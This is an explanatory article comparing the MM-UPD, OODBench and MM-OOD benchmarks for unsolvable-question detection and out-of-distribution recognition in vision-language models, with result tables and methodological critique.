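The benchmark is more lenient about what counts as a refusal. A program built on GPT-4o mini reads the responses and accepts "none of the above", "I cannot answer" or, if the correct option was deleted, that option itself. A model that answers "three" for the picture of the cows therefore gets full credit, which seems right because the answer is more informative than a refusal. Accepting any "I cannot answer" is riskier. Of the 356 mismatched questions, 68 come from MMBench's celebrity-recognition category, and a model trained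 not to identify real people might decline those regardless of the image. Dual accuracy reduces this problem, because the same model would also decline the solvable version of the question and fail the pair.

### Results, and how quickly they age

Miyai and colleagues last revised the paper in June 2025, a month before it appeared at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The new version adds models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL. Each cell in the table gives two figures for dual accuracy. The first is without any hint that a question may be unsolvable, and the second is with a prompt that tells the model to choose an additional option, such as "none of the above", if nothing else fits.

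| Model | Answer missing | Options irrelevant | Image mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.7% / 37.1% | 5.7% / 52.0% | 0.0% / 31.7% |
| GPT-4V | 52.4% / 56.5% | 60.2% / 60.8% | 62.4% / 58.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 4.5% / 25.9% | 5.5% / 27.1% | 2.5% / 47.8% |
| InternVL2-40B | 43.5% / 67.9% | 45.0% / 75.7% | 42.7% / 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.2% / 58.5% | 46.1% / 70.4% | 71.1% / 79.5% |
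| GPT-4o | 45.6% / 59.3% | 56.1% / 68.0% | 65.2% / 66.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4V are now of historical interest, as they show how wide the gap once was between an open model that hardly ever refused and a commercial one that often did. Miyai and colleagues still find a large gap between open and closed models, which they attribute partly to commercial developers training their models to refuse. But with the explicit instruction, InternVL2-40B, an open model, beats GPT-4o on all three types. Even the newer rows date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

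The effect of the instruction is the more lasting result. It raised LLaVA-1.5's score on questions with a missing answer from 0.7% to 37.1%, although the model's visual ability was unchanged. Much of the model's failure without the instruction came from not treating refusal as an available answer. An OOD detector never has this problem, because rejecting an image is one of its two possible outputs.

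This also affects how to read the paper's claim that MM-UPD has little correlation with MMBench. Without a hint, the correlation between a model's ordinary MMBench accuracy and its dual accuracy was 0.15 to 0.27, depending on the type of question. With the instruction, it was 0.63 to 0.65. Some correlation is expected because dual accuracy requires correct answers to the solvable questions. Still, models that are good at ordinary questions tend to be good at unsolvable ones when told that they may refuse.

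To find out whether a failure came from vision or language, the researchers put the correct answer into the prompt. For instance, they would write that there are three cows and ask the model to choose among "two", "four", "eight" and "none of the above". GPT-4o usually chose correctly, so its remaining errors probably came from misreading images. LLaVA-OneVision-7B often picked a wrong option even when told the answer.

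Asking the model to reason step by step raised LLaVA-OneVision-7B from 4.5% to 37.9% on questions with a missing answer. For GPT-4o, self-reflection worked better than step-by-step reasoning on these questions, but it worked partly by making the model refuse more:

| GPT-4o | Standard | Unsolvable | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer missing, no hint | 80.2% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| Answer missing, self-reflection | 69.8% | 75.1% | 55.2% |
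| Image mismatched, no hint | 73.6% | 90.2% | 65.2% |
| Image mismatched, self-reflection | 61.8% | 96.1% | 57.9% |

This resembles raising the threshold of an ordinary detector, which rejects more unknown images but also more known ones. The trade-off was worthwhile on questions with a missing answer, but not on mismatched images, where GPT-4o already refused nine times out of ten.

A test of refusal also needs solvable questions that the models can mostly answer correctly. Miyai and colleagues tried the same procedure on MMMU, a set of expert-level questions, and found that neither the extra option nor the instruction helped. A model that can't identify the correct option can't detect that it is missing. The satellite and texture tests of CLIP had the same problem.

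### OODBench uses the same word for something else

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also tests generative models on what it calls out-of-distribution data, but its categories are ordinary ones such as people and vehicles. An object counts as OOD if it is present but unimportant to the scene, or if it looks unlike a typical example of its kind. A frisbee at the edge of a picture of a dalmatian could qualify, and so could a badly crushed car. Under the label-set definition, both would be in-distribution if the label set included "frisbee" and "car".

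Lin and colleagues argue that collecting unseen categories no longer works, because nobody can list everything a large vision-language model was trained on. This is a good objection to the training-data definition but not to the label-set definition.

They selected the images from four existing datasets, two of everyday scenes (COCO and LVIS) and two of city streets (nuScenes and Cityscapes). People had already labelled the objects in these pictures. Two scoring models, CLIP and BLIP-2, then measured how well each picture $x$ matched each category name $c$. A picture and one of its own categories became an OOD candidate for a scoring model if the score $S(x,c)$ was below 0.05, or if another category scored higher:

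$$\Delta(x,c)=S(x,c)-\max_{c'\ne c}S(x,c')<0$$

Pairs that only one scoring model flagged went into a simpler group, OOD-S, and pairs that both flagged went into a harder one, OOD-H. People checked some of these pairs by hand. After random removals from the largest categories, about 22,000 items remained in OOD-S and 18,000 in OOD-H. The paper describes these 40,000 items both as instance-category pairs and as yes-or-no samples, which can't both be literally right because each pair gets two questions.

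Under the ranking rule as written, only one category can have the highest score for a given picture. If a photograph shows a dog, a frisbee and a bench, at least two of them fail the rule, even if all three are clear. Much of OODBench may therefore consist of ordinary objects that are not the main subject of the picture.

For each pair, the model has to answer "Does this image contain a frisbee?" and "Does this image not contain a frisbee?" The correct answers are opposite, so a model that always says yes scores 50%. Lin and colleagues tested ten models, and these are some of the accuracies:

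| Model | Ordinary pairs | OOD-S | OOD-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73% | 68.65% | 66.26% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79% | 64.54% | 63.22% |

All ten models had accuracies between 85% and 93% on ordinary pairs and between 58% and 69% on the harder group. They mostly failed by overlooking objects. GPT-4o, for example, answered "yes" to 71% of the harder pairs where that was correct, compared with 96% of the ordinary ones. The paper describes a steady decline from ordinary to simpler to harder pairs for every model, but Qwen2.5-VL did better on the harder group than on the simpler one.

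A second set of questions is about how many objects of a category there are, and whether there are more of one category than another. On the harder group of pictures, GPT-4o identified the categories correctly in 76.4% of cases, counted correctly in 36.0%, and got both the counting and the comparison right in 24.4%. On ordinary pictures the figures were 94.8%, 48.3% and 30.8%, so counting was difficult for it there too.

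Some of the drop comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the images. They kept the pairs on which CLIP and BLIP-2 did badly, and generative models often contain image encoders similar to CLIP's. They also tried one to four scoring models and settled on two, the number at which most of the tested models had their lowest accuracy. However, replacing the scoring models with GroupViT and LiT changed the accuracy of four tested models by only about two points or less, so the result is unlikely to depend on a quirk of CLIP or BLIP-2. This does not establish that the images are unfamiliar, because small and half-hidden objects are hard for any model to find, even one trained on millions of them.

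### Good at one, bad at the other

A model should decline to choose an option on MM-UPD's unsolvable questions, but on OODBench it should find the object and say that it is there, so a refusal would be a mistake. A model that detected every object but always picked one of the options given would score 100% on OODBench's yes-or-no questions and have a dual accuracy of zero on MM-UPD. Another model might reliably recognise missing answers when the picture has one large subject, but miss background objects such as frisbees.

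Published results show a milder version of this. Four models appear in both papers, although the versions of GPT-4o may differ:

| Model | OODBench, harder group | MM-UPD, answer missing | MM-UPD, image mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.70% | 32.2% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.77% | 11.5% | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.13% | 45.6% | 65.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 59.05% | 28.5% | 28.4% |

The MM-UPD columns show dual accuracy without a hint. Qwen2-VL is nearly eight points ahead of InternVL2 on OODBench but 17 points behind it on questions with a missing answer. Qwen2-VL leads again on mismatched images, so even two parts of MM-UPD can rank the same pair of models differently.

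The claim that "the model is robust to out-of-distribution inputs" could mean quite different things depending on which of the two benchmarks it is based on. The OODBench paper adds to the ambiguity by calling its data "semantic OOD" in some places and covariate shift in others.

### A generative model as an assistant to CLIP

Generative models can also help with OOD detection in its older form. *Vision Also You Need* introduced MM-OOD, which, like EOE, gives CLIP a list of suggested outlier names. But MM-OOD gets the names from a version of LLaVA that takes images as well as text as input. It does not use LLaVA to evaluate the test images, and it does not involve refusals.

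The method has a separate procedure for each kind of outlier. For near-OOD images, it selects the most typical photograph of each known class, the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to the class average. It then gives LLaVA this photograph and the class name, and prompts it to propose similar classes that are not among the known classes.

This worked badly for far-OOD images because a photograph of a known class kept LLaVA's suggestions close to that class. The researchers therefore had a language model group the known classes into broad categories and propose something unlike them. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, then produced a picture of the proposal, and LLaVA used the picture to suggest a final name.

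With $K$ known and $L$ suggested names, and $p_i(x)$ as the softmax probability of name $i$ among all $K+L$, the score is

$$S(x)=\max_{i\le K}p_i(x)-0.25\,\max_{K<k\le K+L}p_k(x)$$

The paper reports AUROC and FPR95, so its results can be set beside those of other CLIP-based detectors. With birds, cars, food and pets as the known classes, and plants, scenes and textures as the unknown ones, the averages were:

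| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 5.84% | 98.64% |
| Highest CLIP logit | 1.59% | 99.54% |
| EOE with LLaVA | 1.65% | 99.51% |
| MM-OOD with LLaVA | 1.43% | 99.56% |

MM-OOD's largest gain over EOE was on food, where FPR95 fell from 2.22% to 1.12%. On birds, it did slightly worse than EOE. The overall averages are too close to perfect to be much use for comparing the methods, and taking the highest CLIP logit, with no suggested names, does almost as well as the full pipeline.

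Although the paper presents MM-OOD as a zero-shot method, its near-OOD procedure averages the embeddings of labelled images of every known class. By the usual definition, it counts as a method with access to ID images, so its near-OOD results are not comparable with those of MCM or NegLabel.

### A continuation or a different test?

Miyai and colleagues describe unsolvable problem detection as an extension of OOD detection, in which a model should recognise unexpected input and withhold a prediction. How well this description fits depends on the type of question.

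Questions missing the correct answer best fit the label-set definition of out-of-distribution, because the options are a short list of names and the image belongs to none of them. This test is also nearly the same as Miller and colleagues' deletion test of CLIP. Questions with only irrelevant options fit too, and correspond to far-OOD images because none of the options is close to correct. As expected, GPT-4o declined these questions more often (70.0%) than those missing only the correct answer (52.3%).

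A mismatched question contains a false assumption. If someone asks what the man in the red jacket is holding and the picture shows cows, the problem is that there is no such man, not that the cows fall outside a list of classes. Researchers studied unanswerable questions, both in text and about images, before today's generative models existed, and this work continues without reference to OOD detection. For instance, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether multimodal models detect when an instruction refers to a missing object, contradicts the facts or asks for something impossible.

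The prompt matters as much as the type of question. Without a hint, MM-UPD measures whether a model refuses without being told it can. This is useful because ordinary users rarely add "or none of these", but it mixes the model's tendency to refuse with its ability to recognize that no answer fits. With the extra option or the explicit instruction, the task is much closer to OOD detection. Questions with missing or irrelevant answers are therefore probably best described as a continuation of OOD detection when the prompt offers refusal, and the rest of MM-UPD as a more general test of abstention.

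Even the closest part of MM-UPD cannot be compared directly with an ImageNet result, because a typical question has three or four options, while ImageNet has 1,000 class names, and long lists make detection harder. The missing test would give a generative model a long list of class names and ask it to reject images of anything else. A search found no such benchmark from 2026, though ImageNet-X or Fi-ImageNet-1k could supply the images.

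Researchers could compare a generative model with a CLIP-based detector without access to token probabilities. They would give both the same images and the same list of class names, and record how often the generative model accepts known images. In the example of 100 known and 100 unknown images, it accepted 92% of the known ones and 30% of the unknown ones. Researchers could then set the CLIP threshold to accept 92% of the known images too, and compare the share of unknown images that CLIP accepts directly with the 30%.

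Evaluating these models as detectors requires their refusal rate on solvable questions, which standard accuracy does not show. A model that gets 80% of solvable questions right may have refused the other 20% or answered them wrongly, and only the refusals count as false alarms. Wrong names for known images are classification errors and need a separate column. The mismatched set has 356 questions, so the sampling error can reach about five percentage points either way, and the set can be used to detect a large difference between two models but not a small one.
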